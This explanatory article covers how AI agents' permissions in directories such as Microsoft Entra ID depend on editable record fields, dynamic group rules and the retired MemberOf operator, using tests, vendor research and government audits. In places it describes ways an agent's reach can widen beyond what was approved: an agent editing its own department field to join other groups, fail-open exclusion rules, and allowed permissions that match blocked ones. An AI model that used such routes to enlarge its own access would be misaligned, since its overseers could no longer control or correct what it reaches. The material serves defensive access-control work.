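# AI agent permissions that depend on changeable records, and what happens when the records are wrong

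## How a directory record becomes an agent's permission

In computer security, access control determines which accounts may read, change or run which things. An organisation keeps its accounts in a directory, a database with one record per account, and both people and software can have accounts. Some accounts now belong to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through other software. If an agent's permissions depend on the fields of its record, a mistake in one field can change what the agent may do without anyone having to approve the change.

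Administrators have two main ways to grant permissions without going account by account. In role-based access control (RBAC), they give permissions to a role, such as "claims handler", and then assign accounts to it. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), they write rules about attributes, which are named fields such as department or country, instead of assigning accounts to roles. The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines ABAC as allowing or refusing an operation by evaluating attributes of the account, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. A rule might let any account whose department is Claims open any file marked Claims during office hours. The owner of the files doesn't need to know who works in Claims, but no list exists of who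 can open them. To produce one, somebody has to run the rule against every account.

The decision point evaluates the rules, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the action. Often a central service makes the decision and the application that holds the files enforces it. The enforcement point never checks the attributes behind the decision, so it can work perfectly and still let the wrong account in.

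Many organisations combine the two models using groups. In an assigned group, an administrator adds and removes members one by one. In a dynamic group, a rule based on attributes determines who belongs, and the group then grants permissions much as a role would. Microsoft Entra ID, the directory behind Microsoft's cloud services, has the best-documented rules for agents, so many of the examples come from it. A simple Entra rule reads `user.department -eq "Sales"`, and one organisation can have up to 15,000 dynamic groups, according to Microsoft's reference page. Nobody can add or remove members of a dynamic group by hand, so to remove an account, someone must change its record or the rule.

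### From the record to the action

An insurer might run an agent to read claims files and draft letters to claimants. The relevant fields in the agent's record are userType (Member), department (Claims) and employeeType (Agent). The department value passes through several steps before it lets the agent open a file.

A value in a directory record, such as "Claims", starts in a source of record, often the personnel database, where a clerk or a set-up script enters it. Agents can have entries there too. Microsoft lists inclusion in HR systems as one reason to give an agent the kind of account people have. Other fields may come from elsewhere, such as clearance from the security office, so one directory record can have several owners.

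A synchronisation job then copies the value into the directory. The job cannot check whether the agent really works on claims, so it copies the value even if it is wrong. One standard for this kind of copying is SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SCIM as a possible way to manage agents' identities.

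When the value in the directory changes, Entra checks all dynamic group rules to see whether the account should join or leave a group. The agent now satisfies the rule "department = Claims" and joins that group. What it gains depends on what people have attached to the group. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026), a blog post on this problem, lists software licences, applications, Teams, SharePoint sites and automated provisioning among the possibilities. Different people may write the rule and attach the permissions, and either can act without telling the other.

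Finally, the agent receives an access token, which is signed data that it presents when it calls an application. According to Microsoft's account of agent sign-in, each token has one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the resource it is meant for. An application that relies on groups can read them from the token's "groups" field. If the account belongs to too many groups to fit, Microsoft tells developers to have the application look up the memberships in the directory. When the application finds the claims group among the account's memberships, it lets the agent open the file.

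The same value therefore exists in several copies, some older than others. If a clerk corrects the department at 9:05, a token issued at 9:00 still contains the old groups, and an application that trusts the token will keep accepting them until the token expires.

Write access matters as much as delay. Some attributes from an organisation's own servers have settings that let users edit their own values, and Microsoft warns that a group is only as secure as the controls on who can edit the attributes in its rule. If the claims agent's account could edit its own department field, it could move itself into another group without directly editing any permission.

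### Membership and reach

A little notation makes it easier to say what can change. Let $a_t(x)$ be the record of account $x$ at time $t$, and let $r_g$ be the membership rule of group $g$. The members of the group at time $t$ are the accounts whose attributes at that time satisfy the rule:

$$M_g(t) = \{\,x : r_g(a_t(x)) \text{ is true}\,\}$$

Write $P_g(t)$ for the permissions attached to the group. For an account that gets everything through dynamic groups, its reach, meaning everything it can read, change or trigger, is the union of what its groups grant:

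$$R(x,t) = \bigcup_{g\,:\,x \in M_g(t)} P_g(t)$$

Assigned groups and permissions given directly to the account add further terms to the union, and an edit to the record leaves those alone.

The rule, the grant and the record on the right-hand side can all change. Organisations tend to treat changes to the rule or the grant as security changes. A change to the record looks like clerical work, but it can expand or shrink $R(x,t)$ while every $r_g$ and every $P_g$ stays the same. An auditor who finds that this month's rules and grants are identical to last month's still doesn't know whether the agent's reach has changed.

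The insurer has four rules.

| Membership rule | What the group grants | Does the claims agent's correct record satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| userType = Member | Staff intranet | Yes |
| department = Claims | Claims files | Yes |
| department = Payments | Payment ledger | No |
| employeeType ≠ Agent | Customer identity documents | No |

The manager responsible for the agent approved access to claims files only, which is the agent's intended reach. Its actual reach also includes the staff intranet, because whoever wrote the intranet rule took "Member" to mean "colleague". The agent therefore has one permission too many, even though no field in its record is wrong.

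If only the department changes, to Payments, the agent loses the claims files and gains the ledger. If the department is misspelled as "Clams", the agent loses the claims files and gains nothing. But if only the employeeType field is wrong, with "AI Agent" in place of "Agent", the agent gains the customer identity documents, because "AI Agent" is not equal to "Agent". A rule that requires a particular value tends to fail closed when someone mistypes it, because the account no longer matches, the work stops and somebody complains. A rule that excludes a particular value fails open, since nearly every typing mistake satisfies it. The agent keeps working with more access than before, and there may be no complaint to prompt a correction.

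If someone wrongly enters the agent's userType as Guest, the agent drops out of the intranet group and can reach only the claims files, as intended. With the correct userType, it can also reach the intranet. A correct record therefore does not guarantee the right permissions, and an organisation that checks the fields without separately checking what the agent can reach will miss the unintended intranet access.

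An agent's intended reach is harder to specify than a conventional program's. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on, among other questions, how to establish least privilege, the minimum access that a task needs, when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The claims agent's intended reach is easy to state because the example was designed to be simple. For real agents with broader jobs, there may be no such short statement, and a reviewer then has nothing definite to compare the actual reach with.

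### Whose record counts

So far the agent has had one account with one record. In practice, an agent can get its authority from three places, and membership rules affect each differently. In their review of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. Anyone checking whether the record is right therefore first has to know whose record it is.

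An agent can act under its own agent identity, the directory object that represents it as software. Microsoft calls this autonomous access, in which the agent uses permissions that someone has given directly to the identity. In Entra, an agent identity cannot join a dynamic group, so a change of department cannot affect its permissions. Administrators can still manually grant it too many permissions, but Microsoft blocks agent identities from roles such as Global Administrator. That block is a small example of an authority ceiling, an upper limit that no attribute change can raise.

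The agent may also have an agent user account, a second account for systems that accept only users. Each agent identity can have at most one, and someone must create it deliberately. The account has no password and signs in through its parent identity. Once an administrator has linked it, it is "like any other user account" for access purposes, in Microsoft's words. It has the usual fields, including department and userType, and it can join dynamic groups and inherit the access they grant. The claims agent's record belongs to this kind of account.

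With delegated access, an agent acts with a person's rights. If Alice lets an agent manage her calendar, it can do no more with the calendar than she could, and the token represents Alice while also identifying the agent. The agent's own record doesn't affect this access. Membership rules still affect the agent indirectly, because they help determine what Alice can do. The limit on the agent's access therefore depends on Alice's record being correct. If the personnel office mistakenly lists her under Payments, she could open the ledger, and so could an agent working for her with consent to use it.

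An agent may use more than one of these routes on the same day. Someone who reviews only the agent user account's groups would then miss whatever the agent does under its own identity or in Alice's name.

### How a record goes wrong

An attribute error is a value that is wrong, missing or outdated, or that no longer means what the rule's writer assumed. Two other failures don't affect the record but are included here because they also give an agent different access than intended.

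The simplest kind of error is a wrong value, such as "Payments" instead of "Claims" in the agent's record. A clerk may have picked the wrong menu option, or a synchronisation job may have matched the agent to someone else's entry.

A missing value leaves the field null, which is different from containing empty text. If the claims agent's employeeType is null, whether it gets the identity documents depends on how the decision point treats null in a "not equal" test. A value can also be present in one place and missing in another. In *Using employeeType for Dynamic Group membership*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Tatyana (2024) described an organisation that had copied employeeType into its cloud directory for about two years. Administrators could see the value for every employee on screen, but when they tried to build a dynamic group on it, the field was blank for everyone except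 one person. Microsoft's list of properties that Entra rules accept doesn't include employeeType, which may explain the blanks. An insurer on Entra would have to copy employeeType into a custom field, creating another copy that could go blank.

An outdated value is one that used to be correct. For example, the insurer moves its agent from claims to general complaints in March, but nobody tells the personnel office. In June the agent's record still lists its department as "Claims", so the agent can still read claims files. This is probably the hardest of the data errors to catch by inspection, because "Claims" is a valid department and the agent did belong to it.

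The meaning of a value can also change. At an insurer, "agent" already means a person who sells policies. Suppose the personnel office avoids confusion by keeping "Agent" for the salespeople and relabeling the software "Digital worker". Every value is correct under the new vocabulary, but the rule "employeeType ≠ Agent" now gives the claims agent access to the customer identity documents and blocks the salespeople, who may have needed them. A phrase can also have two meanings within one product. Entra's Conditional Access feature sets conditions on sign-in, and Microsoft says its policies for all users leave out agents' user accounts. Microsoft's rule for a dynamic group of all users, however, requires only that the account have a user's object ID. An administrator who takes "all users" to mean everyone in both places will be wrong about one of them.

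An old rule can also cover a new kind of account. For years, the rule "userType = Member" separated staff from guests. When agents receive user accounts with the same value, the rule includes them too, although its text, the staff records and the attached permissions have not changed. This is how the claims agent got access to the intranet. Data cleaning cannot fix the problem, because the records contain no errors.

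Finally, the directory may stop processing a rule. The formula for $M_g(t)$ assumes that the directory evaluates the rule at time $t$, but the directory actually holds $M_g(s)$, where $s$ is the last time it evaluated the rule. The gap is normally short. However, Entra administrators can pause a group's processing, and an evaluation can end in an error. Microsoft shows either condition on the group's page. Until processing resumes, the group's membership doesn't change, so an agent keeps its old access even if someone corrects its record.

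Microsoft is retiring MemberOf, an operator that builds a dynamic group from the members of other groups. Microsoft (2026) announced in August that configurations using it would stop updating after 3 November 2026 and remain "in their last known state", so removed members may keep their access. Some of these rules are still running, because organisations with the Entra ID Governance product have until 31 March 2027, according to AdminDroid, a vendor of administration software. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Drops the memberOf Rule Operator for Dynamic Groups* (2026) describes a related fault that predates the retirement. Two of the groups in a MemberOf rule from 2022 no longer existed, and Entra kept applying the rule to the remaining group without flagging that part of it was invalid.

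## Tests of dynamic group rules on agent accounts

Reading a membership rule written before agents had accounts is not enough to tell whether it now admits them. That depends on the values Entra puts in the agent's record and on how Entra treats details such as empty fields. In August 2026 Merill Fernando ran six rules against a real agent user account and published the results in *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups*. The test is small but seems to be the only published one of its kind.

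### Six rules and two accounts

Fernando created an agent user account under an existing agent identity in a demonstration tenant (one organisation's own copy of the directory) and compared it with an ordinary human member. Fernando tested rules with Microsoft's evaluateDynamicMembership interface because building real groups and waiting for accounts to appear in them would have been slow. The interface takes one account and one candidate rule and returns true or false for the whole rule and for each condition in it, without changing any group. As a control, Fernando also submitted a rule with an invented property, and the interface rejected it.

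In the rules, `-eq` means "equals" and `-ne` means "does not equal".

| Rule | Human member | Agent user account | Who would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(user.objectId -ne null) -and (user.userType -eq "Member")` | true | true | Both |
| The rule above, with `-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)` added | true | false | Human only |
| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -ne null` | false | true | Agent only |
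| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq "<blueprint app ID>"` | false | true | Agents from that blueprint |
| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq ""` | false | false | Nobody |
| `user.identityParentId -ne null` | false | true | Agent only |

The first rule matters most because many administrators are likely to have it. Microsoft's rule manual gives this exact text for creating a group of all members without guests. The rule doesn't check whether an account belongs to a person. Its first condition is always true, because every account has an object ID. Its second condition separates members from guests, and Fernando's new agent account had the value "Member" from the start.

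The second rule adds a condition that separates humans from agents. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that holds settings for one or more agents, and the agent's user account carries the blueprint's identifier. That field is null in a human's account. The added condition is therefore true for the human and false for the agent, and because `-and` requires every condition to hold, the rule excludes the agent. The third rule reverses the test to collect only agents. The sixth also collects only agents, but it tests a different field, which points from the user account to its parent agent identity.

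This check is more reliable than the insurer's rule "employeeType ≠ Agent", which let the claims agent in as soon as somebody typed "AI Agent". The blueprint check keeps the account out if the field has any value, even a wrong one. An agent would get in only if the field were empty, which is unlikely because Entra fills it automatically when it creates the account.

The fourth rule selects the agents made from one blueprint. A blueprint has an application ID and an object ID, and the rule needs the application ID. If an administrator enters the object ID instead, the group has no members and no error message appears.

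The fifth rule matches neither account, although it appears to select accounts without a blueprint. The agent's field holds an identifier, which isn't equal to empty text. The human's field holds null, which Entra doesn't treat as equal to empty text either. Anyone who adds this condition to a staff group to keep agents out will empty the group. The mistake is easy to make because the interface displays a human's null field as an empty pair of quotation marks.

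Fernando did not test the opposite condition, `-ne ""`. If null is not equal to empty text, that condition may well be true for everyone, which would put staff in a group meant for agents. The six results also do not show what happens with the insurer's identity documents when the agent's employeeType is null.

Fernando recommends adding the blueprint condition to broad rules. Where a rule contains `-or`, the position of the brackets decides whether this works. Suppose the insurer wants the human staff of two departments:

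`(user.department -eq "Claims") -or (user.department -eq "Complaints") -and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)`

According to Microsoft's manual, Entra evaluates `-and` before `-or`, so the blueprint condition would apply only to Complaints, and an agent in Claims could join the group without meeting it. An extra pair of brackets around the two department conditions fixes this. Fernando's table doesn't include such a rule, but the result follows from the evaluation order.

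Fernando's test shows what the rule engine returns, but Fernando did not report seeing the agent join a group and open a file. The only evidence for those last steps from record to action is Microsoft's description. The null check has slightly more support, because Daniel Bradley, whom Fernando partly credits for it, had reported that it worked in a second tenant.

Twelve evaluations are enough to show that Microsoft's standard rule can match an agent. Testing a thousand agent accounts of the same kind would add little, because the engine applies the same logic to each. But the evaluations don't show how many organisations have the problem. Agent user accounts are optional, and many organisations may have none. Where they exist, a rule based on department matches only if somebody gave the agent a department, and a match does harm only if the group grants something that matters. Nobody seems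 to have published figures for any of this.

Counting agents is awkward even inside one organisation. According to Microsoft's FAQ, audit logs record an agent's user account as a user, so an administrator has to look up the account behind each entry to find the agents. When someone deletes an agent identity, its user account can no longer sign in, but it stays in the directory and doesn't appear as disabled. A count of the agents in a group can therefore include these unusable accounts.

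### Microsoft's changing statements

In the first half of 2026, Microsoft's documentation was inconsistent about whether dynamic group rules could cover agents' user accounts. In April, Microsoft listed as a known issue that administrators couldn't write rules to include or exclude these accounts, and told them to use assigned groups instead. In May, Microsoft stated on its page about the accounts that they could join groups, "including dynamic groups". The rule manual didn't mention agents at that time. As of June, Microsoft stated in its list of frequently asked questions that rules "don't support targeting" an agent's user account.

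The statements are compatible if "targeting" means singling agents out. On that reading, a rule for all members could include an agent, but no supported condition could specifically select or exclude it. This is close to what Fernando later found, except that such a condition did exist. But a reader could just as easily take "don't support" to mean that dynamic groups ignore agents altogether, and would then see no reason to check the old rules. The advice to use assigned groups doesn't help, because putting an agent in an assigned group doesn't keep it out of a dynamic one.

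According to Fernando, Microsoft clarified in August that Entra evaluates agents' user accounts against rules for users and adds those that match to the group, just as it adds people. Administrators can write a condition that excludes agents, includes only agents or selects those from one blueprint. When Fernando published the test, the rule builder offered the blueprint property, but the manual's table of supported properties did not yet list it.

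That remains the best account of how Entra works. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the agent documentation, has entries into autumn 2026, and none withdraws the August statement. Fernando's result is also stronger evidence here than the wording of any page, because the engine matched the agent regardless of what the June answer meant.

### Limits on groups and direct permissions

Two restrictions prevent the worst damage from dynamic groups. First, an agent identity can't be a member of one, so only the agent's optional user account is exposed. Second, Microsoft bars agents' user accounts from role-assignable groups, which Entra uses to grant directory roles such as User Administrator. It also requires all role-assignable groups to have assigned membership, so a changed attribute can't add any account to one. A wrong department might give the insurer's agent access to the payment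 ledger, but it can't make the agent a directory administrator through a group. Ordinary groups can still grant substantial access, including roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and roles within particular applications.

Neither restriction covers what an administrator gives an agent directly. In research published in June 2026, the security-testing firm Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, spread over 79 resources, to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91 per cent.

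That percentage is a share of permission types, and Compass did not study how many real agents hold them. Most of the 944 may be unremarkable. The six that Compass classed as dangerous are more worrying, because some of them have much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft blocks. For example, Entra refuses an agent Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still lets its holder make sensitive changes to other applications. The list of blocked permissions is meant to work as an authority ceiling, but agents can exceed it if an allowed permission lets them do what a blocked one would.

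Compass found that restrictions on roles were similarly uneven. Entra blocked agents from becoming Global Administrators or Group Administrators, but allowed them to become Exchange Administrators or Windows 365 Administrators. Windows 365 Administrators can manage security groups. Compass found no restrictions on assigning Azure roles to agent identities, even Owner.

An administrator can grant a permission once to an agent blueprint, and every agent identity made from it inherits the permission if the blueprint's settings allow this. According to Compass, inherited permissions don't appear when someone lists what the agent identity itself holds. The insurer could therefore inspect its claims agent, find nothing unusual and miss access that a colleague had granted to all agents of the same type, even if every attribute were correct.

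The research took about two weeks, while Microsoft was still changing the product. Compass did not test agents' user accounts extensively and left out Conditional Access, which can block a sign-in even when the permission exists. At least one limit has changed since. In May Microsoft listed custom roles, which an organisation defines for itself, as unavailable to agents' user accounts. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a later change to the documentation that lists them as available. An organisation that relied on that limit to help cap its agents' permissions would have lost it without changing anything itself.

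### Fields that the account's holder can influence

Fernando's agent matched a rule by accident, but a person can also cause a match on purpose if the rule depends on a field they control. The security company mnemonic described such a case when Entra was still called Azure AD. In its example, an organisation wanted a contractor's staff to manage its virtual machines, so it wrote a rule that admitted any account with the contractor's name in its sign-in name. The rule looked safe because ordinary users couldn't edit their own sign-in names.

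The weakness was in guest accounts. A guest's sign-in name derives from the guest's e-mail address, which people choose themselves, and by default any user of the directory could invite guests. Someone with no right to edit any field could therefore invite a guest whose sign-in name already contained the text the rule matched. The rule, working as written, then added the account to the group, which gave it control of the machines.

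The finding is old, and an organisation may have tightened its guest settings since then, but the reasoning doesn't depend on guests. When a rule grants access based on a field, anyone who can set the field can grant the access. The possible routes mnemonic lists include editing the record, creating an account with chosen values, and editing the system from which the directory copies the value. The group's administrators may not know who can do these things, and the group's page doesn't show it.

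It also matters which records an agent's job lets it edit. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to keep staff records tidy and lets it edit department fields, including its own. A careless bulk correction of department names could then change the agent's group and the groups of every colleague whose record it edits, including people other agents act for.

Some fields are much easier to change than others. An employee may be able to edit a telephone number, and a clerk can edit a department. Microsoft says the link between an agent's user account and its parent identity cannot be changed once it exists, so a rule based on the parent field is a much safer way to recognise agents than one based on a job title or a naming convention.

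### The retirement of MemberOf

In the cases so far, the directory evaluated its rules, and the problems came from the rules or the records. In November 2026, Entra stopped evaluating rules that used MemberOf, which could copy in the members of up to 50 other groups. Microsoft had offered MemberOf as a preview for four years and warned, in *Configure dynamic membership groups with the memberOf attribute*, that it "isn't intended for production use".

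Organisations used the MemberOf preview in production anyway, and some of their suppliers told them to. KnowBe4, which sells security software, included a MemberOf rule in its set-up instructions for customers to paste into Entra. Microsoft explained in August that it was ending the preview because even a single MemberOf rule could affect the processing of dynamic groups across a whole tenant.

The cutoff on 3 November froze the membership of affected groups, but everything attached to them keeps working. New staff don't get access to a group's Teams and SharePoint sites, and software licences stay with whoever held them. Microsoft does something similar with policies that automatically assign bundles of access. *Entitlement Management Access Package Auto Assignment Policy* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Entra quarantines such a policy, which then adds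 and removes nothing until someone removes the MemberOf condition from its rule. The record also shows that Microsoft postponed the cutoff by a week, from 27 October.

Suppose the insurer had built a "Claims project" group from two assigned groups, "Claims handlers" and "Fraud team". On 10 November a manager removes the agent's user account from Claims handlers. A month earlier, Entra would have removed the account from Claims project as well. Now the account stays in Claims project, and the agent keeps its access to the project's files. In the notation used earlier, the directory still holds $M_g(s)$, but $s$ stays at the last evaluation before the cutoff, so the gap $t - s$ grows every day. The manager sees that the agent is no longer in Claims handlers and has no reason to check Claims project.

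Freezing the group prevents new mistakes in a source group from adding more agents. But it also preserves every mistake that existed at the cutoff, and correcting the source group no longer corrects the frozen one.

A frozen group can also obscure who is responsible for an agent. Entra lets a group act as an agent's sponsor, which is responsible for the agent and can disable it. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) announced that sponsor groups must be either dynamic groups or Microsoft 365 groups. If the insurer had built its sponsor group with MemberOf, a manager who changed jobs in mid-November would still count as a sponsor, and the manager's successor would not.

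Redmond (2026) confirms in *New MemberOf Operator for Entra Dynamic Membership Groups* that the retirement went ahead in early November. Bradley (2026) reports in *Entra MemberOf replacement heads behind Governance paywall* that the replacement was still only planned two days after the cutoff. The replacement, MemberOf Next, arrived about two weeks after the cutoff, again as a preview. It requires Entra ID Governance, which costs more than the licence for ordinary dynamic groups. Organisations without that product have to rewrite their rules using attributes, manage the members by hand or leave the groups frozen.

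MemberOf Next groups also update more slowly than ordinary dynamic groups. Microsoft's *Use MemberOf Next and Transitive Reports To in dynamic membership groups (preview)* (2026) says that Entra updates these groups twice a day, and tells administrators not to rely on them to revoke access immediately. An agent removed from a source group just after an update could keep its access for about half a day, during which it may perform thousands of operations an hour.

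Organisations with the Governance product have until 31 March 2027 to migrate, and AdminDroid reports that Microsoft will then automatically migrate whatever they haven't moved. In December 2026, a MemberOf group may therefore be frozen, running on the old system, or updating twice a day on the new one. Its rule can be identical in all three cases because Microsoft kept the operator's name and syntax. An administrator has to check the group's priority setting and processing status to find out which applies. No figures seem to be available on how many groups froze.

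A MemberOf rule could go wrong even while Entra was still processing it. The rule that Office 365 for IT Pros found with two deleted source groups was supposed to include members of three groups whose country was Ireland. A missing source adds nobody, so the group was too small, which is safer than too large. Still, anyone who reviewed the rule's text would have believed that three teams had access when only one did. Administrators move a group to MemberOf Next by changing a setting, not by rewriting the rule, so references to deleted groups may well remain. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft releases MemberOf Next for Entra dynamic groups*, advises checking that every source group still exists.

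The new version accepts only assigned groups as sources, and Microsoft had told administrators to use assigned groups for agents' user accounts. An agent that someone adds by hand to a small group may therefore also become a member of a larger group that uses the small one as a source. This follows from how the operator copies members, but nobody seems to have tested it with an agent.

### Other directories

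Other companies' products have similar rules but differ in whether an administrator can remove a single account by hand. In Oracle's custom access groups, as in Entra, nobody can manually remove a member that a rule added. Oracle's *How do I create membership rules for custom access groups?* explains that members leave when they stop meeting the conditions. Okta allows manual removal and then adds the account to a list of exceptions, so that the rule doesn't immediately add it back. An administrator can therefore quickly remove an agent from the wrong group without finding the incorrect field. However, the exception applies only to that account, so the rule will still add the next agent with the same values.

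Okta's *How to Exclude Users from Automations* also contains an example of a rule that fails open. It suggests keeping service accounts, which belong to software, out of an automated process by using a group with the rule `user.department != "Service"`. This works as long as every service account has exactly that department. An account whose department is "Services" would join the group, and so would an agent whose department is "Claims".

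Immuta (2026), which makes software for controlling access to data, took a different approach in July. It added three built-in groups: All Agents, All Users and All Identities. In Immuta, "All Users" means every account that doesn't belong to an agent. The system maintains the groups and administrators can't edit them, so administrators don't have to find the right property or know how the product treats null, as they do in Entra. The groups' accuracy still depends on Immuta's own record of which accounts are agents, and an agent that someone registered as an ordinary user would presumably be included in All Users.

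None of these companies has published a test like Fernando's, with an agent account and a human account under the same rules. There also seems to be no such test for Google's directory or for Amazon Web Services, where rules can compare tags on an account with tags on a resource. Their users can repeat the test fairly easily, since it needs only two accounts and a way to evaluate a rule without applying it.

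## Incidents, audits and surveys of wrong records and excess access

Fernando's test covered two accounts, so it can't show how often ordinary records are wrong or how often an account with too much access causes harm. Auditors have counted wrong records and leftover access in a few organisations, nearly always for people's accounts. Collections of security breaches are much larger, but it is harder to learn about attributes from them.

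### How often records are wrong

The closest thing to a published error rate for a personnel field comes from the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In its audit *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) looked for contractors who had left but still had access. According to The Washington Times (2024), the IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, and about 10 per cent of those entries were wrong because the contracts had ended.

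These were outdated values, which are hard to spot by inspection. The rate is for one field in one agency, and contractor records may be worse than most, because payroll has to know when an employee leaves, whereas a contracting office has to tell whoever keeps the list when a contract ends. Membership rules often use departments and job titles, and no audit seems to have counted errors in those fields.

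The auditors could confirm remaining access for only a few of the roughly 1,800 wrong entries. They found 63 people who had not returned their access cards and 13 people, less than 1 per cent, who still had network access. Twelve of those 13 could open sensitive taxpayer files. In nearly 300 cases, however, the auditors could not tell what access a former contractor had because the IRS could not find the person's identification number. If all of those people had kept network access, the share with network access would be about 17 per cent.

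There were probably far fewer open accounts than wrong entries because the status field did not decide by itself who could log in. If access were granted through a dynamic group of everyone whose status is Active, it would depend directly on that field. When an organisation moves from manual removal to dynamic groups, errors in its records will therefore probably have a greater effect on access.

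An audit of the US Small Business Administration found that staff had completed less than half of the exit paperwork fully and correctly, according to Federal News Network's *Troy Meyer, Assistant Inspector General for Audit, OIG, SBA* (2015). The agency was supposed to close a leaver's account within 24 hours, but 73 accounts of people who had left were still open. The new value of a directory's status field often comes from an exit form, so if nobody completes the form, the synchronisation job has nothing new to copy.

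### Access that outlasts the job

Another TIGTA audit of the IRS, quoted by TheBlaze, found that 279 people still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023, even though the agency's own access-request system listed them as separated. The status field was right in all 279 cases, but the access wasn't removed when the record changed. The IRS had cut off these people's network access, which in its view reduced the risk without eliminating it.

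A useful rate would divide the 279 by the number of people who had left the IRS after having access to its 276 sensitive systems. Dividing by everyone who had access, more than 91,000 people, gives about 0.3 per cent. That understates the rate, perhaps by a lot, because most of those people still worked there and were supposed to have access.

A smaller audit does give a failure rate among people who should have been removed. The IRS lets some staff use their own phones and tablets for work, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checked 52 participants who left between February and July 2025. The agency had failed to remove 23 of them, or 44 per cent, MeriTalk reports. It removed all 23 the day after TIGTA raised the matter on 1 October, months after they had left.

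All 23 had left through the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees stop work and stay on the payroll for some months, so 44 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary departures. The program may also explain how the failure happened. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the IRS did not consistently remove access to some systems for employees on administrative leave. Someone on leave is still an employee, so a rule that checks only whether a person is employed will keep admitting them even when every field in their record is correct, much as the insurer's intranet rule admits the claims agent.

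Job changes within an organisation matter more for agents than departures do, because a company can reassign an agent in an afternoon. Auditors rarely count job changes. According to FedScoop, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that Customs and Border Protection did not properly review and remove access when staff left or changed roles, but the article gives no rate for either case.

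The same audit found that everyone on the border agency's network, more than 76,000 people, could use one highly privileged service account to change passwords, alter permissions and take over accounts that had access to sensitive data. This access did not depend on errors in personnel records, so correcting every record would not have removed it. An agent working with any of those people's rights might have had the same access.

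These audits provide little evidence about harm. In the phone and tablet case, the IRS showed evidence that none of the 23 had used the agency's network after leaving. That is reassuring about people, who mostly stop working when they leave a job, but an agent may continue. If the insurer reassigns its claims agent but forgets to cancel a nightly task, the agent will keep opening claims files for as long as its access lasts. On the other hand, a former employee might take the customer list to a new employer, which an agent doesn't have. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and no audit seems to have compared agents with people.

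The audits also come from US federal agencies, whose inspectors publish their findings and often choose to examine areas where they expect problems. Private companies commission similar reviews but usually don't publish them. A rate of 10 or 44 per cent shows that such failures can be common in some places, but an insurer could not safely use either figure as an estimate for its own records.

### What breach statistics count

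Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, from the year to October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, collects the data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. The report defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party.

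Verizon classes 1,750 of the breaches, about 8 per cent, as miscellaneous errors. The most common were misdelivery (sending data to the wrong recipient), misconfiguration and loss. Verizon describes misconfiguration as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. That description doesn't cover a mistake in a membership rule, or an agent that gets into the payment ledger because a record lists the wrong department.

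Verizon's 2026 report gives no exact share for misconfiguration. The 2023 edition put it at 21 per cent of error-related breaches. If that share still held, misconfiguration would account for less than 2 per cent of all breaches in the 2026 data. Wrong attributes would account for an unknown part of those, possibly none.

Other cases are left out because Verizon's contributors describe events using a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which defines an error as something done, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently. According to VERIS's *Threat Actions*, this excludes deliberate choices and defaults that later prove unwise. The insurer's intranet rule was a deliberate choice, because it admitted every member, as its author intended. If the agent then leaked something from the intranet, a careful coder might not record an error.

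Attackers also make these incidents harder to count. Suppose a thief takes over the claims agent and uses it to read the ledger, which the agent can open only because a clerk mistyped its department. VERIS's *Response* tells coders not to list an insider as a threat actor if the insider only made a contributory error, so they would probably record the case as hacking. If the agent instead changed figures in the ledger and disclosed nothing, the case would count as an incident but not a breach.

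No public dataset seems to code attribute errors as a cause of incidents. The best candidate is Verizon's *The VERIS Community Database*, a free collection of publicly disclosed incidents. A coder could file a wrong department under several error categories, but none of them shows that an access rule used that field. Each entry has room for a written summary, so a researcher could search the summaries for such cases. The result would not be a rate for all incidents, because the maintainers choose most entries at random but deliberately add healthcare cases and priority incidents, and their published figures stop in January 2018.

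Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the share of breaches caused by errors fell from 25 per cent in the 2024 report to 12 and then 8 per cent. It also reports that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before, so presumably the number of errors rose while the number of other breaches rose faster. The falling share therefore doesn't show that administrators have become more careful. When errors increased in an earlier year, Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* acknowledged that new contributors might explain the increase. The share also varies by region, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa the 2026 figure was 14 per cent, as Computer Weekly reports.

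Verizon also has data on organisations' permissions, whether or not a breach has happened. Some organisations supplied maps of how an intruder could move from one account to another by using the permissions of each. In 16 per cent of these organisations, an intruder who began with an ordinary account had roughly an 80 per cent chance or better of taking over a key administrative account or system. Each permission may look harmless on its own. One might let an account edit a second account, which can edit a third, much as the claims agent could gain access by editing its own department.

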